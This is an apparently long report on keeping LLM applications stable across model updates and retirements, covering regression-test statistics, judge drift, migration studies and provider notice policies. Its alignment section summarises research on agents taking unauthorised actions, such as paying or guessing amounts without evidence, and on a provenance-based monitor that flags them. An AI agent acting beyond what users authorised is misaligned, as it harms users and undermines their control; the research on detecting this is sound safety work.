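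Cost limits how much of this testing a team can do. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is fewer than 196 runs, but about right for a test that checks only for falls and treats the old pass rate as exactly known. At $5 to $15 per run, one regression check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Those prices are for complex agents running on the most expensive models. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227, or about three cents each. Testing a trip advisor that only writes text would probably cost closer to three cents a run.

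Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. If a new model leaves the visa reminder out of the first ten answers, the developer doesn't need the other 186. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping early cut the number of runs by 78%. The developer has to use a test designed for early stopping, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at the first bad result causes many more false alarms. Bhardwaj also allows a verdict of "inconclusive" alongside pass and fail, which is more accurate than a pass when a test was too small to detect anything.

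### Why twenty tests produce false alarms

Suppose an update has not changed the agent's behaviour, and the developer tests 20 independent requirements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A team that investigates false alarms after most updates may soon stop taking the tests seriously.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each requirement is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even if the requirements aren't independent, but the visa test would then need about 373 outputs per version instead of 196. False-discovery control, which Xu and Wu used, is less strict and usually suits a long list of requirements better.

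A method that requires less testing is to rerun only the requirements that raised an alarm, using fresh requests. A false alarm then has to occur twice, which brings the overall chance of one back to about 5%. However, this method will miss some real losses. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting a loss, both rounds will detect it only 64% of the time.

The threshold for each requirement should depend on how bad it would be to miss a change. Failing to notice that an agent has stopped giving visa reminders is much worse than investigating a false alarm, so the developer might test that requirement at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, and apply the correction to requirements about style.

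### Releasing the new version

The test requests never cover everything customers ask. A developer can first run the new model on copies of real requests without showing anyone its answers, then send it a small share of real traffic. If the trip advisor receives 1,000 requests a day and 5% go to the new model, collecting 196 answers takes four days. If 40% of the requests concern foreign trips, collecting 196 answers about those trips takes ten days. In a release that lasts one afternoon, a developer can therefore catch crashes and very large losses, but not a ten-point fall in visa reminders.

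To roll back, the developer has to restore the old model, prompt and settings together, because a prompt rewritten for the new model may work badly on the old one. Rollback is impossible once the provider retires the old model, and it doesn't undo bookings an agent has already made.

### Testing agents that act

An agent's final message is weak evidence of what it did, so tests have to look at its actions. For the agent that books the Lisbon trip, they could include these checks:

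| What to check | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The system contains one flight and one hotel, with matching dates and a total within the budget | Misses a booking that the agent made and then cancelled for a fee |
| Forbidden actions | The agent makes no payment before the customer has confirmed the dates | Misses harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid |
| Path taken | The agent read the fare rules before it bought the ticket | Can fail an agent that found another good way to do the job |

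A test of the final state can require an exact match with one correct result, as Toloka's did, or check only the properties that matter. An exact match catches additions nobody requested, such as a second support ticket, but it is too strict for a task with several acceptable results, such as booking a trip where more than one hotel would be suitable.

Badagi and colleagues explain that an agent's steps matter even when its result is right, because faulty steps can lead to a correct answer once and may fail the next time. For example, an agent that bought a refundable ticket without reading the fare rules was lucky. It is usually better to check for a few essential steps than to require a fixed sequence, because a new model may take different steps that work just as well.

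Bhardwaj uses the path differently, reducing each run to a short numerical summary of features such as the tools the agent used. In the experiments, comparing these summaries detected 86% of behavioural changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. A detected change only shows the developer where to look, because a different path isn't necessarily a worse one.

Testing can't show that an agent never takes a forbidden action. If 100 runs contain no violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true violation rate is still about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. For unauthorised payments, having the harness block the action until the customer confirms is safer than relying on a test.

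### When the judge changes

A judging model can change just as the application's model can, as Yu and colleagues found when they replaced the model that graded search results. Pinning the judge's snapshot helps for a while. Scripts don't change when a model is updated, so they are worth using for any requirement a script can check.

The developer can detect a change in the judge by keeping a fixed set of old outputs with human verdicts and having the judge regrade them at every test. Suppose the trip advisor's score for visa reminders falls from 95% to 88%. If the judge now gives 89% to saved outputs that it scored at 95% in January, most of the fall comes from the judge.

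When developers have to replace a judge, the new judge should grade the old application's saved outputs as well as the new application's outputs. Comparing the new judge's scores with the old judge's would mix the effect of changing the judge with the effect of changing the application. Developers also need to check the new judge against human verdicts, since it may miss different problems than the old one did.

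A judge can also be more accurate for one model's answers than for another's. Casey and colleagues assume that their judge is equally accurate for all models. They consider this reasonable because it could consult reference answers, but warn that a judge without them would need further testing.

### Two migrations

Tursio's search application turns business questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the application's tests passed on GPT-4-32k, the model the company later replaced. With the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

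Many of the failures involved things the prompts had left the model to infer. For example, GPT-4.1 omitted the sorting instruction for questions about periods such as the "last three months". The team added explicit rules and worked examples, which lengthened the prompts from a few lines to a page, and every test then passed on GPT-4.1.

The company also drew 110 questions from hundreds of real workloads and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. The hardest ones depend on conditions that a user implies without stating. For each new model, the team runs these questions, uses the provider's guide to rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes. It then runs the older regression tests and adds new questions if any of those fail. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say this procedure reduces the time to a couple of weeks.

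A team that rewrites its prompts until every test passes will score 100% on those tests, however the prompts perform on other questions. It would be better to set some questions aside and use them only for a final check.

Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month for Verint, a software company. Their procedure has six steps:

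1. Select models that meet the company's rules on cost, privacy and other risks.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the required output format.
3. Count how often each model says it can't answer, and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop any that refuse significantly more often, respond significantly more slowly or are measurably less correct.
5. Check the style of the answers, and adjust the prompt if necessary.
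6. Choose models that together cover every region and feature.

The team chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work involving files. On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B's estimated correctness was 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. Rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, by hand or automatically, did not clearly improve results. Tursio's experience was different, so a developer should test the old prompt on the new model before rewriting it.

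The calculation behind these estimates allows for the metric's errors, but it assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the metric judges it, even though the assessors had found most answers correct. This assumption makes the estimated differences smaller, so a real loss could look smaller than it was.

The style check also shows how hard it is to test for new problems. It searched for a few unwanted phrases that earlier versions of the system had produced, such as "according to", and Casey and colleagues left anything new to the company's usual quality checks. They did record answer length, although there was no written requirement for it. On public test questions, Nova 2 Lite's median answer had 49 words, while the old model's had 108.5. The lengths were similar on the company's own questions, so customers may never notice the change.

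### Can developers predict regressions without running the new model?

Developers can't test for it reliably. Sheng and Lu tested whether various signals could identify the items that would flip from right to wrong after the update. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random flip as riskier than a random item that stayed right, so 50% is no better than guessing. Only signals from the old model alone, such as its confidence in its answer, are available before anyone runs the new model. This confidence scored 74% to 84% on one set of multiple-choice questions, but only 44% to 64% on a set of short programming tasks. Two other measures of the old model's uncertainty, both for multiple-choice questions only, brought no consistent improvement.

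The remaining signals require running the new model. Some use the new model alone, while others compare the two models' probabilities or internal states. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, scoring 82% to 85%, but that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly. Developers often don't know which questions those are. On all questions, the score fell to between 59% and 63%. Comparisons between the two models helped more often with code and harder mathematics, but no signal was best for every task and update, and combining signals rarely helped. Most providers of closed models don't expose the internal data that these comparisons require.

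Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three examples they discuss gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming tasks. They also chose the risk signal after seeing the results. Running the new model on the developer's own requests is still the better guide, and it is cheap for most applications.

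### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Developers can only rerun the tests after an update if they know it happened. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to detect changes in a model that users can send requests to but can't inspect. The user records the model's responses to certain inputs, sends the same inputs later, and decides whether the model has changed. The method has to balance false alarms against missed changes and keep the repeated checks cheap.

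A model can change a good deal and still give the same short answer, so comparing its text is a fairly insensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to its words. These also vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares them statistically instead of checking for an exact match. It can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples), but it works only if the provider returns the probabilities, and Ma and colleagues note that many don't.

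A detector this sensitive will report many changes that no customer would notice, and it doesn't show whether the application got better or worse. An alarm should therefore trigger a test of every requirement on the full list. The developer should also log the complete prompt, the settings and the model name with every request. Otherwise, they may blame the provider for a change caused by a colleague's edit to the system prompt.

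## How do developers and providers handle model changes in practice?

When a provider retires a model, applications that use it have to switch to another one or stop working, unless the provider redirects their requests to a different model, as sometimes happens. Providers give two weeks to a year of notice. In open-source projects, most switches happen after the deadline and typically change little more than the model name.

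### Migrations on GitHub

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, for commits (saved sets of changes) that moved a project off a model retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The study had four steps:

1. Kim combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". The searches found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026.
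2. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement. In 3,933 cases, the provider had already shut the model down.
3. Two people independently read 300 of the matched commits. They agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Many of the rest just updated a list of models.
4. Kim used the share of genuine migrations in each group to correct the overall results.

After this correction, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median commit was 39 days late. Popular projects migrated no faster than obscure ones. Experience did not seem to help either. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards.

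In Kim's hand-checked sample, only 40% of the genuine late migrations were repairs to a product in use, although the abstract describes late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some of those projects may have had no active users, while other developers may have fixed an outage without mentioning it. If the 40% holds generally, about a third of all migrations were late repairs.

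The search also missed projects that never migrated and commits that didn't name the old model. Companies with private code may behave differently.

### Changing the name and little else

In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. Most of these edits were small, but some kinds of application needed much more work:

| Kind of application | Median files changed | Median lines added | Migrated after shutdown (uncorrected) |
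|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Searches documents before answering | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a model with extra training | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The last group needed the most work because extra training applies to one particular model, and developers have to repeat it on the replacement.

Only 8% of commit messages mentioned a change to the prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. These figures understate how much developers test, since the new code added a check or evaluation line in 11% of cases, 16% of migrations changed a test file, and developers can run existing tests without changing or mentioning them. Even so, most of the commits contain no sign that anyone compared the two models. Tafreshipour and colleagues had found a similar lack of tests for prompt edits.

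Replacing a model late makes it harder to compare the old and new ones. Casey and colleagues point out that a team replacing a model can use the old one to judge what quality is acceptable. The team largely loses this advantage when the old model is shut down, unless somebody saved its answers.

Large companies have to treat model migration as routine. Verint, where Casey and colleagues work, has more than a dozen products that use language models and has had to replace retired models about once every 12 months. Each retirement affects every product built on that model.

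### Failures that look like answers

A request to a retired model normally returns an error. Many programs catch errors so that users don't see a crash, but this can also hide the retirement. Kim calls this silent failure and found it in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%. Some applications showed an apologetic chat message, some returned an empty result, and some switched to a demonstration mode. One application for identifying dogs began answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

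In that case the model had stopped answering and the application substituted a constant, whereas in the silent regressions described earlier a working model answers differently. The dog app's fault is much easier to detect because a photograph of a poodle would expose it immediately, though a test that used only a photograph of a golden retriever would still pass. Kim recommends that code around a model report failures visibly, since a graceful fallback can hide an outage for weeks.

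Changing the model name doesn't always restore service, because the replacement may reject the old settings. For example, the October 21, 2026 version of Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs send requests) no longer accepts temperature, which controls how random the output is. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells developers to guide the model through the prompt instead, so the prompt has to specify something that developers used to control with a setting.

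### How much notice do providers give?

The three largest Western providers have different rules. The entries for Google's stable models come from its cloud platform's rules as of May 2026.

| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, possibly 2 weeks for previews | The standard API stops accepting requests |
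| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail with a "not found" error |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews; for stable models, a date announced once the next stable version is out | Requests typically fail with a "not found" error |

OpenAI allows itself shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027. This three-month notice is half the minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason on its deprecation page. The list includes two of the three GPT-4o snapshots that Yang and colleagues compared, so researchers will soon be unable to repeat that experiment through the standard API.

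Anthropic gave about six months' notice for model retirements announced in the first half of 2025. Every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Tripathi and colleagues needed a couple of months for their first migration, which would have used up the whole notice period. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can use these dates to plan long before formal notice arrives.

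Google blocks new access to a stable model on its cloud platform one month before retiring it. Retirement dates can also change. On September 14, 2026, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that the retirement of an image model had been postponed from October 2 to March 15, 2027. A team that had hurried to meet the October deadline learned of the five-month extension less than three weeks before that deadline.

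Notice of a model change is of little use if there is no suitable replacement. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness application explains that its data must stay in Canada, but the recommended newer models seem to be available only through American, European or global locations. The developer also found two different dates, October 20 in an email and October 16 in the documentation.

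Emails announcing a model's retirement don't always reach the people who need them. Kim found several developers who had learned of a retirement from the resulting error, and notes that the account receiving the email may belong to a contractor. Anthropic tells customers who use its models through cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves instead of waiting for an email.

### Does longer notice prevent late migrations?

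A year's notice seems to help, but Kim's results give much less evidence that six months is better than two. The next table groups the study's individual retirements by length of notice. It leaves out Google, which doesn't publish its announcement dates, and uses shares from before the correction for false matches.

| Notice | What the provider retired | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
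| 60–62 days | Four Claude retirements | 1,368 | 85% |
| 76–114 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | 388 | 92% |
| 179–183 days | Four OpenAI retirements | 264 | 81% |
| 234 days | GPT-4o realtime preview | 105 | 71% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 217 | 14% |

Kim estimates that making the notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters. Starting from 85% late with two months' notice, that would mean about 51% of migrations were late with six months' notice. The actual figure was 81%, so the estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API, which differs from the others in two ways.

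First, it was an interface for building assistants, not a model. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, and they are more likely to plan ahead for a large job. Second, it closed on August 26, 2026, only about a month before Kim stopped collecting data. Across the study, only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month of shutdown. If the same pattern holds here, the final share of late migrations would be closer to 37% than 14%. That is still far below the shares in the other rows, so a year's notice may well be useful.

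A firm retirement date may also matter. In the first week after three of Anthropic's 60-day retirements, Kim counted 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week. Google moved the date for Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and developers left the model at a nearly constant rate from February to July, with no rush before the deadline or wave of repairs after it. Kim can't tell from commits whether Google shut the model down gradually or whether few of these projects depended on it.

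### What pinning a snapshot buys

A developer who pins a snapshot decides when to change models, at least for a while. That leaves time to compare the old and new models before any customer sees a difference.

Pinning stops protecting a team when the provider retires the snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. OpenAI will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, about 16 months after its date. Pinning therefore replaces several small changes at unknown times with one larger change at a known time. A team moving from Sonnet 4.5 to the recommended Sonnet 5.5 skips Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and has to deal with the combined effect of all three updates.

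Using a model's undated name doesn't necessarily avoid the shutdown. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had pinned a GPT-5 mini snapshot asks whether the undated name, "gpt-5-mini", will keep working. OpenAI's table lists both names for the same shutdown. Anthropic likewise retired the undated name for Sonnet 4.5 together with the snapshot.

Pinning can cause an outage if nobody tracks when the pinned model will be retired, although Kim found that developers blamed a pinned snapshot in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations. An automatic check could compare the model names in a project's code with the providers' retirement dates and block a software release when a date is close. Programs can now request each model's shutdown date from OpenAI. Such a check would prevent an outage but couldn't show whether the replacement model mentions visas.

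Software that can switch between providers also helps less than one might expect. Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's study were in projects that already had such software, and those projects were about as late as the others (70%).

Developers can keep a model indefinitely if they have its weights and run it themselves. For many products this isn't practical because, as Casey and colleagues explain, the models are often proprietary or too large for a company to host.

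### When a provider sends requests to another model

A provider can route requests for an old model name to a different model instead of returning an error. On September 10, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would send every request for V4 Pro, its larger model, to the new V4.1 Flash. Requests would be charged at V4.1 Flash's prices, and the arrangement would last until a new Pro model was ready. To justify the change, DeepSeek cited tests by several parties in which V4.1 Flash did better than V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed.

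According to its *Change Log*, DeepSeek later withdrew the plan and decided "in response to user demand" to keep offering V4 Pro after September 14. It did retire the smaller model, V4 Flash, and now temporarily routes requests under that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

The name "deepseek-v4-flash" has referred to at least three models since April 2026, although it looks like the name of a fixed version. The first was a preview. On July 31, DeepSeek replaced it with a version that had the same architecture and new post-training, and V4.1 Flash followed in September. DeepSeek changed the model behind an older name, "deepseek-chat", 11 times between May 2024 and April 2026, including twice within eight days in September 2025.

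Rerouting is better than an outage for an application with complete requirements and tests, but it can be worse for one that depends on unstated defaults. Developers learn from an error that the old model is gone, but they may not notice a rerouted request, because it still returns a fluent itinerary, from a model that nobody on the team chose. Kim suggests that providers put a retirement warning in each API response, where the running software can detect it. Providers could put the same kind of warning in rerouted responses, so that the application keeps working and the developer knows to test it.

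### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models mainly to free up computing hardware for new releases. OpenAI presents retirement as part of launching safer and more capable models. DeepSeek's reasons include running costs, since V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter as much fast chip memory as the previous generation to store the text it is working on.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models forces users to leave models they value, prevents researchers from studying them, and creates risks to safety and possibly to the models' welfare. It has promised to preserve the weights of old models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until it does, applications that depended on a retired model can't use the preserved weights.

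Customers can sometimes persuade a provider to change a decision, as DeepSeek's users did. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the release of GPT-5, after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, but left the API unchanged.

However, only 8% of the migrations in Kim's study that named a destination went to another provider. Kim concludes that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. But the same figure suggests that they also lose few by giving short notice, so they have no strong commercial reason to extend it.

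### What providers could do

Providers could describe changes in behaviour more precisely than OpenAI and Anthropic do in their migration guides. DeepSeek's change log consists largely of benchmark scores, though a May 2025 entry included a warning that an updated model might use more tokens on complex tasks. A more useful note would report losses as well as gains, including how many test items the old model handled reliably and the new one doesn't, so that developers would know where to look first.

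A longer overlap between old and new models would give developers more time to compare them, but it is expensive for the provider because both models need hardware. OpenAI already lets some customers buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so large companies may be able to pay for an overlap that small developers can't afford.

Providers could also train new models for compatibility with old ones. Ordinary training gives equal weight to fixing an old error and making a new one. Compatibility training adds an extra penalty when the new model fails on an example that the old one got right. A larger penalty prevents more of these negative flips, but it can also limit how much the new model improves, especially if the new model copies the old one's answers too closely.

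This works only for behaviour that appears in the provider's examples and that someone has marked as correct. A provider that has never seen the trip advisor's itineraries has no reason to protect the visa reminder. The developer could instead save the old model's good answers and train the new model on them, but OpenAI is phasing this out. Most customers can already no longer start such training on its self-serve platform, and the rest will lose the option on January 6, 2027.

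## Is this an alignment problem or an engineering problem?

Suppose a travel assistant stops reminding users about visas after a model update, and border officials turn away a traveller who doesn't have one. The developer never asked for the reminder, and the company that trained the model never promised it. This could be seen as an engineering failure, because the developer left out a requirement and had no test for it. It could also be seen as an alignment failure, because a good assistant wouldn't have needed the instruction. The label matters because it suggests who should fix the problem.

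### Whose intention counts?

Here, a system is aligned if it does what its principals intend. Principals are the people or organisations it acts for. The trip advisor's principals are the traveller, the developer and the AI company.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks the instructions given to a model. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. "Guidelines" come last and are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

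This ranking settles conflicts between instructions. If a developer tells a maths tutor to give only hints and a student demands the full solution, the tutor keeps giving hints. The ranking is less useful when the developer has written nothing on the subject. If a prompt doesn't mention visas, the developer may have forgotten them, may not care about them or may cover them elsewhere on the website, and nothing in the model's input shows which.

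For such cases, OpenAI tells the model to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". A recipe app's assistant should therefore decline a question about sports news, even though its prompt doesn't forbid the subject. By the same reasoning, the trip advisor should probably mention visas, since the traveller needs to know about them and few developers would object.

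OpenAI also limits what the model may do on its own initiative. The model can suggest ways to settle a quarrel with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague without being asked. A trip advisor that followed this rule could remind a customer about a visa but could not apply for one unless the customer asked.

### The case for engineering

Yang and colleagues, including the software engineering researcher Christian Kästner, treat unstated requirements as an old problem that prompting has made worse. If an accounting program lacked a tax form because the customer never asked for one, people wouldn't blame the compiler that turned the programmer's code into a working program.

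The best argument for treating this as an engineering problem is that only the developer knows what the product is for. A model can't learn from training that one travel company sells only domestic tours, or that another emails visa advice to every customer, but the developer can find this out by asking a colleague.

Developers can also start using the remedies described earlier, such as a list of requirements and regression tests, without waiting for a better model. Yang and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering for finding possible harms before they occur. A long list of requirements could be easier to manage if it were split among several components. For example, one component might check entry rules and another plan the route, each with its own tests.

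The evidence is stronger for the individual steps than for the whole process. Yang and colleagues did not study developers using the process, and they acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to real projects.

The comparison with ordinary software also leaves out the programmer's judgement. Incomplete specifications used to work partly because programmers filled the gaps sensibly or asked about them. A model that does the programmer's job has to exercise some of that judgement too.

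### The case for alignment

Even a careful developer can't write complete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on decades of work in economics and law to explain why. A complete contract would cover every action in every possible situation, and real contracts never do. For example, someone who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, even if the contract doesn't mention their condition.

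Their paper is about reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour, but several of their reasons apply equally well to prompts:

| Why contracts are incomplete | How the trip advisor's prompt could have the same problem |
|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every situation | The developer doesn't think of visas |
| Working out and writing every term costs too much | Covering every country's entry rules would take months |
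| Some terms are impossible to describe or check precisely | The developer wants advice that sounds like a well-travelled friend |
| The parties expect to revise the contract later | The developer plans to add instructions when customers complain |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some misalignment results from bad drafting, but they regard the general problem as "fundamental and not merely the result of poor engineering".

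People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. One day a vase is in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

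They argue that AI systems need a similar ability to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to weigh that against taking them. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because what people condemn depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, for example, hardly anyone would mind a broken vase.

Language models have an advantage over that robot because their training data includes a lot of text about vases and visas. As the security experiments showed, they don't always use this information, and how readily they use it depends partly on training.

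Testing can also make unmeasured behaviour worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that rewarding easily measured work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a developer who keeps rewriting a prompt until the agent meets every listed requirement could lose a useful behaviour that isn't on the list.

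However, implied terms cover only what people broadly agree on. The mover knows not to break the vase, but she can't know which room the client wants the boxes in unless someone tells her. A travel company's preference for non-stop flights is more like the choice of room. The mover also faces the consequences of her own mistakes, whereas the traveller and the developer bear the consequences when the model makes one.

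### When a guess counts as misalignment

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, turn part of the alignment view into a check that runs before an agent acts. Provenance is the record of where something came from. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, looks for evidence behind each proposed action in the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier steps. It asks three questions:

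1. Is this the right tool? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money is wrong.
2. Do the details come from the evidence? An amount of $300 does not.
3. Does the evidence support only this action? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask.

Under the last question, the agent counts as misaligned even if it guessed correctly that the user wanted to pay, because it had no good reason to think so. This standard suits a safety check, which has to be made before anyone knows whether the guess was right.

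But the rule is too strict for many tasks if taken literally. If a search finds ten suitable hotels in Lisbon, the evidence supports ten different bookings, and the rule would block them all. OpenAI's Model Spec offers a more practical approach, in which the agent and the user first agree on what the agent may do. In its example of a business trip to London, the agent lists the dates, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. It asks for corrections once, before booking anything.

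She and colleagues compared their check with simply asking a model whether an action was misaligned. They used recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, one of requests with missing information and one of workplace tasks. The figures are averages over the 11 models that did the checking.

| | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, incomplete requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
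| Misaligned runs missed, workplace tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, incomplete requests (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, workplace tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The improvement on incomplete requests is large. False alarms there rose by about one run, which could be chance with only 34 runs. Some of the successful workplace runs may have depended on lucky guesses, so stopping them wasn't necessarily a mistake. The check cost about one cent per case on commercial models.

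GPT-5 produced the runs for the incomplete requests. Of the 182 runs that She and colleagues kept, 148 contained a misaligned action. They chose tests in which agents tend to act without necessary information, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday use.

Their work also shows that the two views overlap. They call the failure misalignment, but their remedy comes from software engineering, where teams have long traced each part of a program to the requirement it implements.

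### Dividing the work

A third view is that AI companies and developers share responsibility. Companies should provide sensible, stable defaults, and developers should specify what is particular to their product. The idea of implied terms in contract law suggests how to divide these responsibilities. The company should try to provide any behaviour that most people who know the trade would expect without being told, and the developer should state anything those people would have to ask about.

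| Behaviour | Whose job? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mention visa rules for foreign trips | The AI company's | Travellers expect this from any competent advisor |
| Leave unrelated files alone | The AI company's | Almost everyone wants this |
| Recommend non-stop flights first | The developer's | Travel companies differ |
| Leave visa advice to a partner company | The developer's | The model can't know about the arrangement |

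OpenAI designs its defaults in a similar way. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Defaults let people predict what a model will do without writing full instructions each time. The Model Spec's example is a request for code, where the user may want a detailed explanation or just a program that runs. A model could work this out from general principles on every request, but OpenAI considers that impractical and less predictable.

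The third view doesn't require a default to suit everyone, as long as developers can override it and know that it exists. This answers the objection that the same default can't suit everybody, a point OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes about ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week.

No general specification can list the duties of every trade, so a developer can't look up whether the model will mention visas. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec. Under the third view, developers can therefore cut more from their prompts than from their tests.

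### When the specification itself is unclear

Behaviour specifications have gaps of their own. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for them by writing requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. Their method had four steps:

1. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
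2. Three models wrote a request for each pair, plus versions in which the user already favours one side. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value.
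4. For each value, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores. The larger of the two was the request's disagreement score, and 1.5 or more counted as high.

The process produced over 410,000 requests, and the researchers identified about 300,000 of them as sufficiently distinct. Models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Differences between companies' models are unsurprising, because each company trains for different behaviour. Disagreement among OpenAI's models is more informative, because OpenAI trains them all to follow its Model Spec.

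Zhang and colleagues had three judging models check five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, and used the majority verdict. An answer failed if the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 requests.

| | Random requests | Requests with high disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
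| All five answers failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the bottom row. If very different answers all fail, the instructions in the text may conflict. For example, OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. When a user requests risky information that a researcher might legitimately need, either answering or refusing can look wrong.

However, this explains only a small part of the disagreement. For about 95% of the high-disagreement requests, at least one model gave an acceptable answer, so it was usually possible to comply with the text, but some models didn't. Hard requests might also cause both disagreement and failure, even where the text is clear.

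The top row is closer to the trip advisor's problem. In 17.9% of the high-disagreement cases, the models gave clearly different answers and all the answers passed. For instance, when a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The answers with suggestions were more useful, but the judges had no basis in the Model Spec for preferring them.

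The judges also interpreted the text differently, and any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of verdicts. When a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, the model supplied one. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. Judges could disagree in the same way about an itinerary that contains no errors but could mislead the traveller by leaving out a visa reminder.

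The study covers only OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one publicly available at the time. It also tests conflicts between values, which most unstated requirements don't involve. Its results therefore show that a long, careful specification can leave room for different behaviour, but not how often this affects ordinary products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

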